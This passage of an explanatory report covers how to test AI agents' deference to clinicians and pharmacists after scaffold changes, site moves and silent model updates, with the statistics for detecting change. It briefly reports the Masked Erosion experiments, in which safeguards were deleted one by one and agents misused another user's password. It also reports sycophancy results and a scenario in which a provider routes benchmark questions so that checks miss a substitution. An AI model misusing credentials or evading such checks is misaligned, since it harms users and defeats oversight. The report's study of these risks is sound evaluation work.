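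The hospital could measure how a pharmacist's availability affects the agent. It would keep the model fixed and send it the same incomplete requests in three conditions: a pharmacist who answers within a minute, a pharmacist who answers the next morning, and no way to ask. It would mix in complete requests to catch needless questions. If the agent asks a question on 90% of the incomplete requests in the first condition but guesses on half of them in the second, the result from the first condition doesn't justify letting it work at night.

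### One model in several scaffolds

Gringras (2026) ran the largest of these comparisons in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. He tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on questions from four safety benchmarks, first directly and then through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers in all. In the ReAct scaffold, the model could alternate between reasoning and using simple tools such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the answer and the first could revise it once. The map-reduce scaffold split each question into parts, gave them to separate workers and combined their answers.

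| Set-up | Safe answers, all benchmarks pooled |
|---|---|
| Direct question | 75.9% |
| ReAct | 75.1% |
| Multi-agent with critic | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% |

Most of the questions were multiple choice, and map-reduce usually removed the answer options before the workers saw the question. Gringras therefore suspects that the scaffold changed what the benchmark measured, and that the models may not have become less safe. In a separate experiment, switching the same questions between multiple-choice and open-ended formats moved safety scores by about 5 to 20 points on three benchmarks. Under either explanation, a hospital can't use the direct score to judge the system in the new scaffold.

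Splitting a task could also harm deference in a way the benchmarks didn't test. If one worker checks the dose, another checks for interactions and a third writes the label, each may do its part correctly without detecting that the kidney test is missing.

The averages also hide large differences between models. On a benchmark of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion, Opus 4.6 gave non-sycophantic answers 16.8 points less often under map-reduce, while Llama 4 gave them 18.8 points more often on the same questions. Gringras built the experiment mainly with Opus, which could have favoured that model, but there was still an overall drop of 5.6 points under map-reduce when he left Opus out.

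The result closest to deference comes from questions about people where the text doesn't give enough information and the right answer is "unknown". The models chose "unknown" 96.8% of the time when asked directly and 98.6% with the critic, so the critic cut failures to abstain by more than half. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 30.9% to 32.0%, which could be chance. The critic seems to help with this kind of question, but choosing "unknown" from a list is far easier than noticing that a form doesn't offer that option.

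Scaffolds also affect which model scores best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely ability rankings of the same models agreed across different scaffolds. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on one benchmark, where the rankings had little in common, to 0.852 on another. The lower figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.004 to 0.577. Still, a hospital that chooses a model by its results in the developer's scaffold may find that a different model does better in the hospital's own scaffold.

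### The same software at a new site

Moving an AI system to a new site is the closest parallel to a clinician's move. Suppose a second hospital installs the prescription agent with the same snapshot, prompt and tools. Its clinics use different abbreviations, its records system keeps blood results in a separate place, and its pharmacists go home at six. The agent may be as capable as before, but no pharmacist will be there to answer the questions it sends in the evening.

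Breast screening provides better measurements than prescribing because many sites run the same AI reader on images from different machines. The reader scores each mammogram (a breast X-ray), and women who score above a threshold are recalled for further examination. Like a referral, a recall hands a doubtful case to people. Setting the threshold too low overloads them with healthy women, while setting it too high misses cancers.

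A study published in 2023 showed that a software upgrade to mammography machines can raise the recall rate of an unchanged AI reader. At a screening service in north-east Scotland, a commercial AI reader would have recalled 48% of women at the vendor's threshold, while the service itself had recalled 5%. After researchers fitted a new threshold to the site, they noticed that the AI's recalls jumped on different dates on different machines. The dates matched an upgrade of the machines' own software. The AI's monthly recall rate was between 8% and 13% with the old software and between 24% and 39% with the new. The first human reader's rate stayed below 8% throughout. Separate thresholds for each software version brought the AI's overall recall rate down to 13%, and it still caught 277 of 303 cancers.

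Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, had the same problem with Google's AI reader. They ran it at 12 London sites in 2023 without letting it influence care, using a threshold based on images from 2016. It flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks they adjusted the threshold, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

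The system still ranked cases as well as before. A standard measure of this ability is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the system scores a randomly chosen cancer above a randomly chosen healthy case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.98 both in the older images and in the live test. However, the old evidence no longer supported the threshold at which the system handed cases over. Google employs Kelly and several of his colleagues, though the finding does not favor the product.

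*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite error in Switzerland, when one commercial AI reader was tested on 22,673 mammograms from three makes of machine. With the same threshold for all three, the AI flagged 90.5% of cancers on Siemens and GE machines but only 65.7% on the Philips machine, where it flagged 5% of all women. Radiologists had caught 33 of the 35 cancers on the Philips images, so image quality doesn't explain the AI's misses. According to an executive at the vendor, most of the AI's training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

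A separate threshold for the Philips machine raised the share to 77.1%, or 27 of the 35 cancers. The figures are rough because there were so few cancers, and Blum and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same images they used to measure the improvement, which tends to exaggerate it. They still judged the AI's performance on that machine poor and suggest that some devices may have to be used without it.

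A system can also lose its ability to tell cases apart, and changing the threshold won't restore it. *Saliency of breast lesions in breast cancer detection using artificial intelligence*, another older result, tested four mammography systems on images from outside their development sites, a change of setting like the orthopaedic trainee's move to intensive care. Their AUCs were 0.256 to 0.361 lower than their developers had reported, and the highest was only about 0.69.

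The second hospital could follow Kelly and colleagues' silent trial by letting the prescription agent process real requests for two weeks without acting on them, while pharmacists handled every request as usual. A jump in referrals would show up within days. Missed referrals would take longer to find, because they are rare and somebody has to check the requests that the agent would have handled alone. In the London trial, only 73 of the 9,266 women had a cancer that screening detected, and cancers that everyone missed could take years to appear.

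## Unannounced changes and how to detect them

A hospital can compare two versions of its agent only if it knows that the agent has changed, and a hospital that rents the model often depends on the provider to tell it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change in a deployed system's behaviour that the provider hasn't both disclosed and tied to a named version and date. Tightening a safety filter without telling anyone is a silent update even though the weights stay the same, whereas releasing new weights under a new name and describing them is not.

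### What can change behind one name

An alias is a name that refers to successive versions of a model. DeepSeek's release notes list ten releases in nineteen months under the single name deepseek-chat. A hospital that tested the first release and never changed its settings would have ended up using a much later model.

A provider can also keep the same model but store its weights less precisely, rounding each one to fewer bits to save memory and money. This is called quantisation, and it slightly changes how likely the model is to choose each word. Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models, discloses that it serves gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format. Groq, another host, serves the same weights without stating the precision.

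Without changing the model itself, a provider may also route some requests to a different one when demand is high, revise the system prompt, or add a separate program (a classifier) that screens requests or replies. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own service doesn't, so the same model can behave differently depending on where the hospital buys it.

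Some changes are not intended by the provider. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Grok chatbot on X ran with altered system prompts on three occasions in 2025, because of rogue employees or faulty updates. That year, infrastructure faults at Anthropic also made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

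### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that sell access to their own models, and seven hosts, on what they tell the public about such changes. Their scorecard has 29 questions about version names, change logs, the retirement of old models and similar topics, plus four more for hosts. One rater answered the questions using public documents and ordinary access to each service, mostly around May 2026. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified each score.

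| What the company does | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offers model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 |
| Documents a name that stays fixed to one snapshot | 5 |
| Publishes a list of which snapshot each alias currently means | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot that it evaluated | 1, in part |
| Lets an outsider tie a served response to its safety evaluation | 0 |

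Anthropic, the company in the fifth row, states in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that the evaluations used the final released snapshot. But some figures on dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including ones without safeguards, so they don't all describe the model customers use.

OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives detailed safety scores for systems it calls gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Customers can request a dated snapshot, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the report doesn't specify which snapshot produced the scores. Even if it did, customers would have to trust the provider that their replies came from that snapshot. The provider supplies the version name returned with each reply, and Facchini's repeat test showed that answers can change while the dated name stays the same.

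The co-author did not score the companies afresh in the audit, so we don't know how often two raters would agree. The zero in the last row is probably more reliable than the totals, because the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples on every question where all the companies scored zero. The scorecard measures disclosure rather than conduct, so a company with a low score may never have changed a model without announcing it.

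One host, Replicate, identifies each deployed model by a content hash, a short code computed from the model's files, so changing the files changes the code. A hospital that recorded the hash with its test results could later request exactly the same files, but it would still have to trust Replicate to run those files.

Special hardware could remove most of that remaining need for trust. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that can certify which software and weights they are running. When the researchers served a small model this way, it processed 3% less text per second with 64 simultaneous requests and 15% less with one. The slowdown seems bearable, but only the provider can add this protection.

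Contracts can also limit testing. Six of the nine companies either restrict benchmarking explicitly or have clauses on competing products that could plausibly cover it. A hospital that plans to test its agent regularly should check that its contract allows this.

### Testing whether two sets of replies come from the same system

Checking whether the same prompts reproduce saved replies is not a reliable way to detect a changed model, because an unchanged model can also reply differently. Even with the model's deliberate randomness switched off, small numerical differences between machines can change a word and everything after it. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several commercial services and to their own copies of the same two models, and the outputs never matched exactly.

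Asking the model what it is doesn't work much better. The tested models could usually name their family and developer but not their size or precision, and a system prompt could make them claim to be something else. Benchmark scores may also barely change. On a general knowledge test, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% at full precision and 77.8% after rounding to 8 bits.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead ask whether two collections of replies could have come from the same source. The user sends the same prompts several times on each of two occasions and compares the replies token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). The measure of difference is

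E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 × E[k(a, b)]

In this formula, a and a′ are two replies from the first occasion, b and b′ are two from the second, k is the number of positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token, and E is the average. Suppose two replies from March agree at 20 of 50 positions on average, as do two from October, but a March reply and an October reply agree at only 14. The difference is then 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12. It would be close to zero if nothing had changed.

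To find out whether a difference of 12 is larger than chance would produce, the user can pool all the replies, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the difference, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a difference at least as large as the real one, the user concludes that the source has changed. This threshold sets the false alarm rate at 5%.

In simulations with 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for rounded or watermarked versions of five models. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written.) It also detected a model fine-tuned on computer code more than half the time, even though the prompts came from Wikipedia.

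In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints (the addresses customers send requests to) for four of Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published, one of them by about as much as another company's model would. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, though the paper states that no provider saw the results before publication.

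Cai and colleagues had less success with the same test. On smaller models, it detected 8-bit rounding less than 20% of the time. On larger models, it did no better than chance when only a fifth of the replies came from the rounded version. A provider that reroutes a minority of requests at busy times could therefore go undetected. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, a 2026 paper on services that resell access to models, addresses this problem by estimating what share of requests goes to a substitute.

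A hospital can measure a test's false alarm rate by comparing two batches of replies from the same afternoon. The test's power is harder to measure because the hospital can't alter a closed model to see whether the test detects the change. *DiFR* (2025) describes a rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues that needs only one reply to each prompt from the provider. However, it compares that reply with a local copy of the model, which a customer of a closed model doesn't have.

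### Cheaper alarms

Running the full comparison every hour would be expensive, so researchers have looked for changes in the first token of a reply. Before choosing a token, a model assigns a probability to every possible token. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, which contain much more information than the chosen token alone.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly send the single letter "x", ask for one token back, and average each candidate token's log probability. The averages vary from hour to hour, so the researchers use random splits, as Gao and colleagues do, to judge whether two periods differ. On small models they had deliberately altered, they could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through a large marketplace returned log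 probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, the 2026 paper, removes that requirement. Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts at which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. With randomness switched off, most prompts always give the same first token, but a tied prompt sometimes gives one of the two and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change in the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

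A single tied prompt is an unreliable test for changes, because an unchanged model with two equally likely tokens will give the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time (2 × ½³). If five such prompts behave independently, all five will do this only about once in a thousand checks (0.25⁵). The researchers use five prompts, send each three times, and average the differences.

The table compares the methods on deliberately altered models. As with the mammogram readers, the AUC measures how well a method tells two groups apart, here altered and unaltered models.

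| Method | What the provider must return | Cost of hourly checks for a year | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing whole replies (Gao and colleagues' test) | Text | $146 | 0.67 |
| Algebra questions from a benchmark | Text | $332 | 0.88 |
| Tracking log probabilities | Log probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Watching tied prompts | First token | $2.20 | 0.90 |

The last row comes from the later paper, which used more models and some even smaller alterations, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. Many of the alterations were too small to matter to most users. Gao and colleagues' test is much better at detecting when a provider swaps in a different model.

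A hospital can't tell from an AUC of 0.9 how many false alarms to expect, because that depends on where it sets the threshold. A test run every hour runs 8,760 times a year, so even a 1% false alarm rate would produce about 88 false alarms. In their own monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues therefore reported a change only when the score rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They monitored 189 endpoints for up to about four months and found 37 suspected changes, or a little under one per endpoint per year. Almost all involved models with publicly available weights, and none involved OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

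Nobody has confirmed what those 37 changes were. Two of the providers the researchers contacted declined to give details, and two didn't reply. Using the tied prompts, Chauvin and colleagues found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints over 23 days, and one did match an entry in Together AI's public change log. The company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion.

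### From a different reply to a different decision

None of these alarms shows whether the prescription agent still refers the right requests. In one of the 37 suspected changes, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens into text. Even the larger differences that Gao and colleagues measured were only a moderate guide to accuracy. Across pairs of endpoints, the difference in replies accounted for about 39% of the variation in the gap between the two endpoints' scores on a coding test.

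A sensible arrangement is therefore to run a cheap alarm often and follow it with a test of deference. For this the hospital needs a regression set, a fixed set of test cases that it runs on every version so that changes in behaviour can be seen. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple measure for comparing the results, which they call behavioural drift:

D = P[g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x)]

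Here x is a request, and g₁(x) and g₂(x) are the old and new versions' outcomes for it, such as answering, abstaining, escalating or taking an action. D is the chance that the two outcomes differ.

Suppose the hospital's regression set has 300 cases that call for deference. The old version defers on 240 of them (80%) and the new version on 210 (70%). Because the hospital ran both versions on the same cases, it can also see which responses changed.

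| | New version defers | New version acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version defers** | 195 | 45 |
| **Old version acts alone** | 15 | 45 |

After the update, the system stopped deferring in 45 of the 300 cases and started deferring in 15 others, so 60 outcomes changed and the drift is 20%. Deferrals fell by a net 30 cases, or 10 percentage points. These figures count every form of deference as one outcome. If the hospital also counted a switch from asking a question to escalating, the drift could be higher.

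Drift alone doesn't show whether deference got better or worse. An update that lost 30 deferrals and gained 30 others would also have a drift of 20%, with no net fall in deferrals. Abbas and colleagues make the same point and use drift to pick out requests to inspect. In the earlier example, a pharmacist would start with the 45 lost deferrals. Drift also misses a change in content when the type of outcome stays the same. If both versions renew a prescription but the new one writes the wrong dose, the drift for that request is zero.

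McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, shows whether the fall could be chance. It ignores the 240 cases on which the versions agree and compares the losses with the gains:

(45 − 15)² / (45 + 15) = 900 / 60 = 15

If the update had not changed deference overall, losses and gains would be about equally common. This figure would then exceed 3.84 in only about 5% of tests and reach 15 in about one in 10,000. With a 95% margin of error, the true fall is between about 5 and 15 points.

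The agent may also vary between runs without any update. The hospital can measure this by running the old version twice. If 5% of its outcomes differ between those runs, a drift of 5% after an update is no cause for alarm. Random variation tends to produce equal numbers of losses and gains, so it raises the drift without creating a net fall.

### How many cases the test needs

Testing the two versions on different cases takes a larger sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70%, with a two-sided false alarm rate of 5%, the hospital would need this many cases for each version:

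(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 290

The 1.96 comes from the false alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The bracket after them measures how much each version's results vary from case to case, and 0.1 is the size of the fall.

With the same cases for both versions, the drift takes the place of that variation:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 − 0.1²) / 0.1² ≈ 150

Pairing roughly halves the number of cases for each version, and the pharmacists have to mark only one set of 150 cases instead of two sets of 290. This reduction depends on the versions making the same decision on most cases. If their decisions were unrelated, the drift would be 38%, and the paired test would also need 290 cases.

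The hospital's first test of its agent contained only 40 requests that needed a pharmacist, and the agent referred 36. Suppose that after an update it misses five of those 36 but refers one of the four it had missed before. The share it refers falls from 90% to 80%, but McNemar's statistic is 16 / 6, or about 2.7, so the hospital couldn't rule out chance. A test set large enough to support the original permission may therefore be too small to show that an update has made the agent worse.

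A silent update makes pairing harder because the old version may no longer be available when the hospital notices. In that case, the hospital can compare the new version only with results it has already stored. If it stored only a total, such as 240 out of 300, it can compare two percentages, but for McNemar's test it needs the old outcome for every case.

It also needs a second set of cases that the agent should handle alone, because the 300 cases in the example can't show whether the agent defers needlessly.

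### Changes that the tests can miss

A check that sends only the letter "x" can miss a change that affects only certain requests. If the provider adds a classifier that screens messages about opioids, or routes only long requests to a smaller model, the reply to "x" may stay the same. The hospital can reduce this risk by including some prompts that resemble its real work. It should also run the checks at different times of day, because a provider that switches to a lighter model at busy times may pass every check run at three in the morning.

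Checks can also fail if the provider recognises them. Cai and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could send well-known benchmark questions to the advertised model and everything else to a cheaper one. A hospital's own unpublished test cases are harder to recognise.

Even an honest provider's update can introduce failures that a familiar test set doesn't contain, because people usually build test sets from mistakes they have already seen. Suppose a new kind of failure affects 1 request in 200. If the hospital drew its 300 cases at random from current requests, there would still be a 22% chance that none showed the failure (0.995³⁰⁰). A set it assembled two years ago, before the children's clinic joined, might never show it.

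Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend also testing each update on new cases that reflect how requests have shifted. After an unannounced update, the hospital can't run those cases on the old version if the provider has withdrawn it, but it can still estimate how often the new version defers on them. If that rate is lower than before, the cause may be the update or harder cases. Abraham and Bucknall want providers to disclose more of these changes, and they propose criteria for when a change should prompt retesting.

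## How much old evidence counts after a change

Suppose the prescription agent has handled 300 requests that the hospital picked at random, and pharmacists checked all 300 and found no unassisted errors. The provider then replaces the model. The hospital could rely on the 300 results as if nothing had changed, or discard them and test another 300 requests. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, report that safety assessors often do one or the other, and argue that both are unsatisfactory. Full reuse can make an assessor overconfident, while starting again wastes information that was expensive to collect.

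### Counting trials in which nothing failed

A clean record doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the agent made unassisted errors on 1% of requests, it would still get through 300 independent requests without one about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). The hospital can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. In general, the bound p after n trials without a failure satisfies

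(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A hospital that wanted 99% confidence would need about 460 clean trials for the same 1% bound.

The power prior, which the statisticians Ibrahim and Chen introduced in 2000, lets the hospital count old trials in part. It gives them a weight a between 0 and 1, where 0 discards them and 1 counts them like new ones. Formally, it raises the likelihood of the old results (their probability at each possible failure rate) to the power a. For 300 clean trials the likelihood is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, so the power a gives the likelihood of 300 × a clean trials. To keep an upper bound of p with no failures in either batch, the hospital needs roughly

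a × old trials + new trials ≥ 3/p

With 300 old trials and a bound of 1%, the requirement is as follows.

| Weight on old trials | Old trials count as | New clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 240 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 150 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 240 |
| 0 | 0 | 300 |

The data seldom settle which row applies. Sixty requests without a failure on the new version are compatible with a failure rate of almost 5%, so they can't show that the new version is as good as the old. If the provider argues for a weight of 0.8 and a cautious pharmacist for 0.2, they may agree about every test result but choose different weights because they disagree about what the update did to the agent.

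Some statistical methods use the data to estimate how much weight old evidence should get, but these methods are biased. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) shows that one popular method can give old data no weight but can never give them the same weight as new data, even when the two sets agree.

Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, instead calculates the best weight from the size of the difference between old and new. For results that are either success or failure, it is

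a = 1 / (2 × N × D + 1)

N is the number of old trials, and D measures how far apart the old and new success rates are, with zero meaning no difference. In one of Reznik's examples, the success rate was 45% in 1,000 old trials and is now 50%. The best weight is about 0.09, so the old trials count as about 90. Even a million old trials would count as only about 100.

To use this formula, the hospital would have to estimate D, and it would learn most about D by testing the new version, ideally in a paired comparison with the old one. Reznik says a rough estimate is enough, but his weighting is designed to predict well on average, not to give a safe upper bound.

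The ceiling of 100 trials points to a flaw in choosing a weight without considering the number of old trials. A hospital with 30,000 clean requests on the old version could give them a weight of only 0.01, count them as 300 and skip new tests. But having more tests of the old version doesn't reduce how much the update may have changed the agent.

### What a small doubt costs

Suppose the hospital is 95% sure that the failure rate is still 1% after the update, but sees a 5% chance that it is now 20%, perhaps because the agent has stopped referring requests with missing test results. The expected failure rate is

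0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%

That is nearly double the old rate, and more than half of it comes from the unlikely case. More trials of the old version wouldn't reduce the doubt, which is about the new version.

The hospital is worried that all 300 old trials may have become irrelevant at once. Translating 95% confidence into a weight of 0.95 would be a mistake, because it would only make each trial slightly less informative. The 300 trials would then count as 285, and the upper bound would rise only from 1% to about 1.05%.

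A few new trials can remove most of this doubt. An agent that fails 20% of the time would handle 20 requests without an error only about 1% of the time. If the agent makes no errors in 20 requests, the chance that its failure rate is 20% falls from 5% to less than 0.1%, and its expected failure rate falls to about 1.01%.

A smaller decline is harder to rule out. If the hospital sees a 5% chance that the rate has risen to 3%, the expected rate is only 1.1%, but 20 clean requests lower that chance only to about 3.4%. A short test after an update can therefore detect a collapse, but detecting a modest decline would take hundreds of requests.

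### Replacing software with a version thought to be better

Engineers who assess emergency shutdown systems for nuclear reactors face a similar problem when a new system replaces one with a long record. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, work out what an assessor can claim about the new system if she thinks, but isn't certain, that it is at least as good as the old one.

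Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, asks the assessor for only a few beliefs. It then considers every probability distribution that fits those beliefs and uses the one with the worst prediction. The central belief is a level of confidence, c, that the new system fails no more often than the old:

P(new failure rate ≤ old failure rate) = c

If the assessor knows that the old failure rate is p, the worst case before any new tests is that the new system is only as good as the old one if she is right, and fails every time if she is wrong. The expected failure rate is then

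c × p + (1 − c) × 1

For an old rate of 0.1% and 90% confidence, this comes to about 10.1%, or about a hundred times the old rate. This is the earlier mixture with 20% replaced by 100%, the most pessimistic possible figure.

New tests improve the prediction quickly at first. The next table gives worst-case expected failure rates for the new system when the assessor is 99% sure that the old failure rate is at most 0.1%.

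| Confidence that the new system is no worse | No tests | 10 clean tests | 1,000 clean tests | 10,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11.1% | 0.51% | 0.104% | 0.100% |
| 99% | 2.1% | 0.17% | 0.101% | 0.100% |
| 100% | 1.1% | 0.14% | 0.100% | 0.100% |

No number of clean tests brings the figure below 0.1%. The assessor has said only that the old rate is probably at most 0.1%, so in the worst case it is exactly 0.1% and the new system is no better. To get a lower figure, she must say more about how good the old system might be. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the old system has no faults, and is 90% confident in the replacement, 10,000 clean tests bring the worst case down to about 0.004%. A 50% chance of no faults may be reasonable for a small shutdown program that engineers can analyse completely, but it would be hard to defend for a language model that reads free text.

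An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one might start with her beliefs about the old system's failure rate and update them with the new system's test results. Most surprisingly, Littlewood and colleagues show that this seemingly cautious method is optimistic. In one of their examples, the old system's expected failure rate is about 0.1%. After 100,000 clean tests, the method gives an expected rate of about 0.0009% for the new system, but the worst case is 0.0026%, about three times as high.

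This happens because tests easily rule out high failure rates. The new system may have improved on a bad old one just enough to pass the tests while still failing occasionally. If the assessor copies her old beliefs, she leaves out this possibility.

Old evidence doesn't always reduce the amount of testing needed. Littlewood and colleagues compare their results with those from the formula behind the rule of three, which they use with 99% confidence and no old evidence. To claim a failure rate of about 0.011%, the formula requires about 40,000 clean tests. Their method requires 100,000 if the assessor is 90% confident that the new system is no worse than the old one. For a different claim, an assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse needs a little over half as many tests as the formula requires. The comparison is rough because the formula gives an upper bound, while their method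 gives a worst-case average.

The method also depends on c, and Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had quantified it. Their examples use arbitrary values. They suggest that programmers who fix a bug are more likely to improve the software than to harm it, so 50% might be a cautious value for a bug fix. A new language model is a much broader change, and better average accuracy wouldn't justify high confidence that it also defers at least as well as the old one.

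The same mathematics applies if the software stays the same but its environment changes, as when a second hospital installs the prescription agent. The assessor then believes that the new environment is no harder than the old one. Engineers made this assumption when they reused a guidance component from the Ariane IV rocket in Ariane V, and they were wrong.

In an example from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, a self-driving car moves from winter to summer driving with its software unchanged. Adverse conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones, and an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, she can be at least 84.4% confident that the car fails in no more than 1 in 1,000 scenarios. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to about 89.9%.

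They estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, a weight of 0.12 each. The benefit then levels off, so more winter driving would add little. They leave software updates to future work, and the example gives no reason to think 0.12 is the right weight for a new version of the prescription agent.

### A doctor's absence as a discount

We can apply the same reasoning to a doctor who has been away from practice by letting the weight halve at regular intervals:

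a = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the time away and h is the half-life, the time after which an old case counts half as much. The half-life is an assumption, since nobody has measured one for entrustment. Suppose an anaesthetist had 300 cases without a serious error before a break of two and a half years, as long as Jonker's absence from paediatric work. The table shows how many more such cases she would need after the break to restore a 1% bound.

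| Assumed half-life | Weight after 30 months | Old cases count as | New clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.03 | 9 | 291 |
| 1 year | 0.18 | 53 | 247 |
| 2 years | 0.42 | 126 | 174 |
| 5 years | 0.71 | 212 | 88 |

Plausible answers range from a few weeks of supervised work to many months. A committee would do better to show several half-lives, as in the table, and explain which one it finds most plausible. Reporting the result from a single half-life as a calculation would hide the judgement involved in choosing it.

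A low weight means that the hospital knows less about the anaesthetist, not that she has got worse. With a half-life of one year, the upper bound on her error rate rises from 1% to about 5.5%, even if she has kept all her skill. If her skill has faded, the formula sets the bound too low, because it still counts 53 successes from when she was better. The hospital may also need separate half-lives for her skill and her deference, since nothing shows that they fade at the same rate.

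This formula makes little sense for a stored model, whose parameters don't change with time. In Reznik's analysis, gradually lowering the weight on old data as new results arrive brings no benefit if the difference between the old and new success rates is fixed, as it would be after a single update. It can help if the success rate keeps drifting, as a doctor's might during a long absence or an agent's might if its patients gradually change.

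### What could justify a high weight

The best reason to keep most of the old evidence is that the change is narrow and documented. If the hospital changes only the typeface on its prescription labels, a step that comes after the agent's work, the 300 results should count almost in full. Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, describe a method for tracing the effects of such changes and demonstrate it on a family of medical devices. The method starts from an assurance case, a structured argument that connects each safety claim to its evidence, and marks the parts that a change makes outdated.

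This works best if engineers know which parts of the system depend on which others. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of robots that change after deployment, observes that changes are easier to audit when they happen outside the model's weights. But a change that is easy to document, such as a new sentence in a prompt, can still have large effects.

Shared lineage is a weaker reason to count old evidence. In *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues use the operating experience of earlier, similar systems to support claims about a new one. Language models have so far shown modest stability within model families, which suggests that a new version from the same developer deserves more trust than a model from an unfamiliar one. But the developer may have changed its training data or methods, and a customer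 usually can't check.

A record of harmless updates is also evidence, but updates are few. Suppose tests after each of an agent's first ten updates found no loss of deference. If we treat the updates as independent trials, the exact version of the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 26% on the share of updates that do harm. To lower the bound to the 5% doubt in the earlier mixture, the hospital would need about 60 harmless updates, and by then the early ones might be weak evidence about the provider's current methods.

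A series of passed tests can also hide a loss of protection. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) studied agents whose written instructions changed repeatedly. An automatic check kept a change only if the agent did better on a batch of tasks. The agent's notes sometimes contained another user's working password, and four overlapping safeguards were meant to stop the agent from using it. In one case, the check also looked for misuse, yet it accepted the deletion of three safeguards in a row because the remaining one was enough. At the end, the agent misused passwords in 2.5% of runs with the original model and in 57.5% with a weaker model given the same instructions.

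These experiments show that an agent may pass ten tests because of the same surviving safeguard. A hospital that later moved to a cheaper model could lose that safeguard too. Before giving much weight to test results from earlier updates, it could switch off one safeguard at a time in a test environment and see whether the others still worked. The experiments don't show how often agents lose safeguards in ordinary use, because in most of them the researchers proposed the deletions themselves.

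### When the trials don't count as 300

The rule of three assumes independent trials. Suppose the 300 requests came from only 30 patients, with ten nearly identical renewals each. If the agent handles all of a patient's requests the same way, the hospital has 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is almost 10% instead of 1%. *AgentS4D* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents, accounts for this problem in its margins of error by resampling the 76 original tasks and keeping together all the test cases from each one.

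If the hospital doesn't know how closely the trials are related, it can't solve the problem just by running more of them. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that a longer clean record can eventually reduce an assessor's confidence if she doubts that the tests are independent, because a very long run of successes may show that the tests keep repeating one easy situation. A resident's record has the same weakness if all 300 of her cases came from one ward where an experienced nurse prompted her to call.

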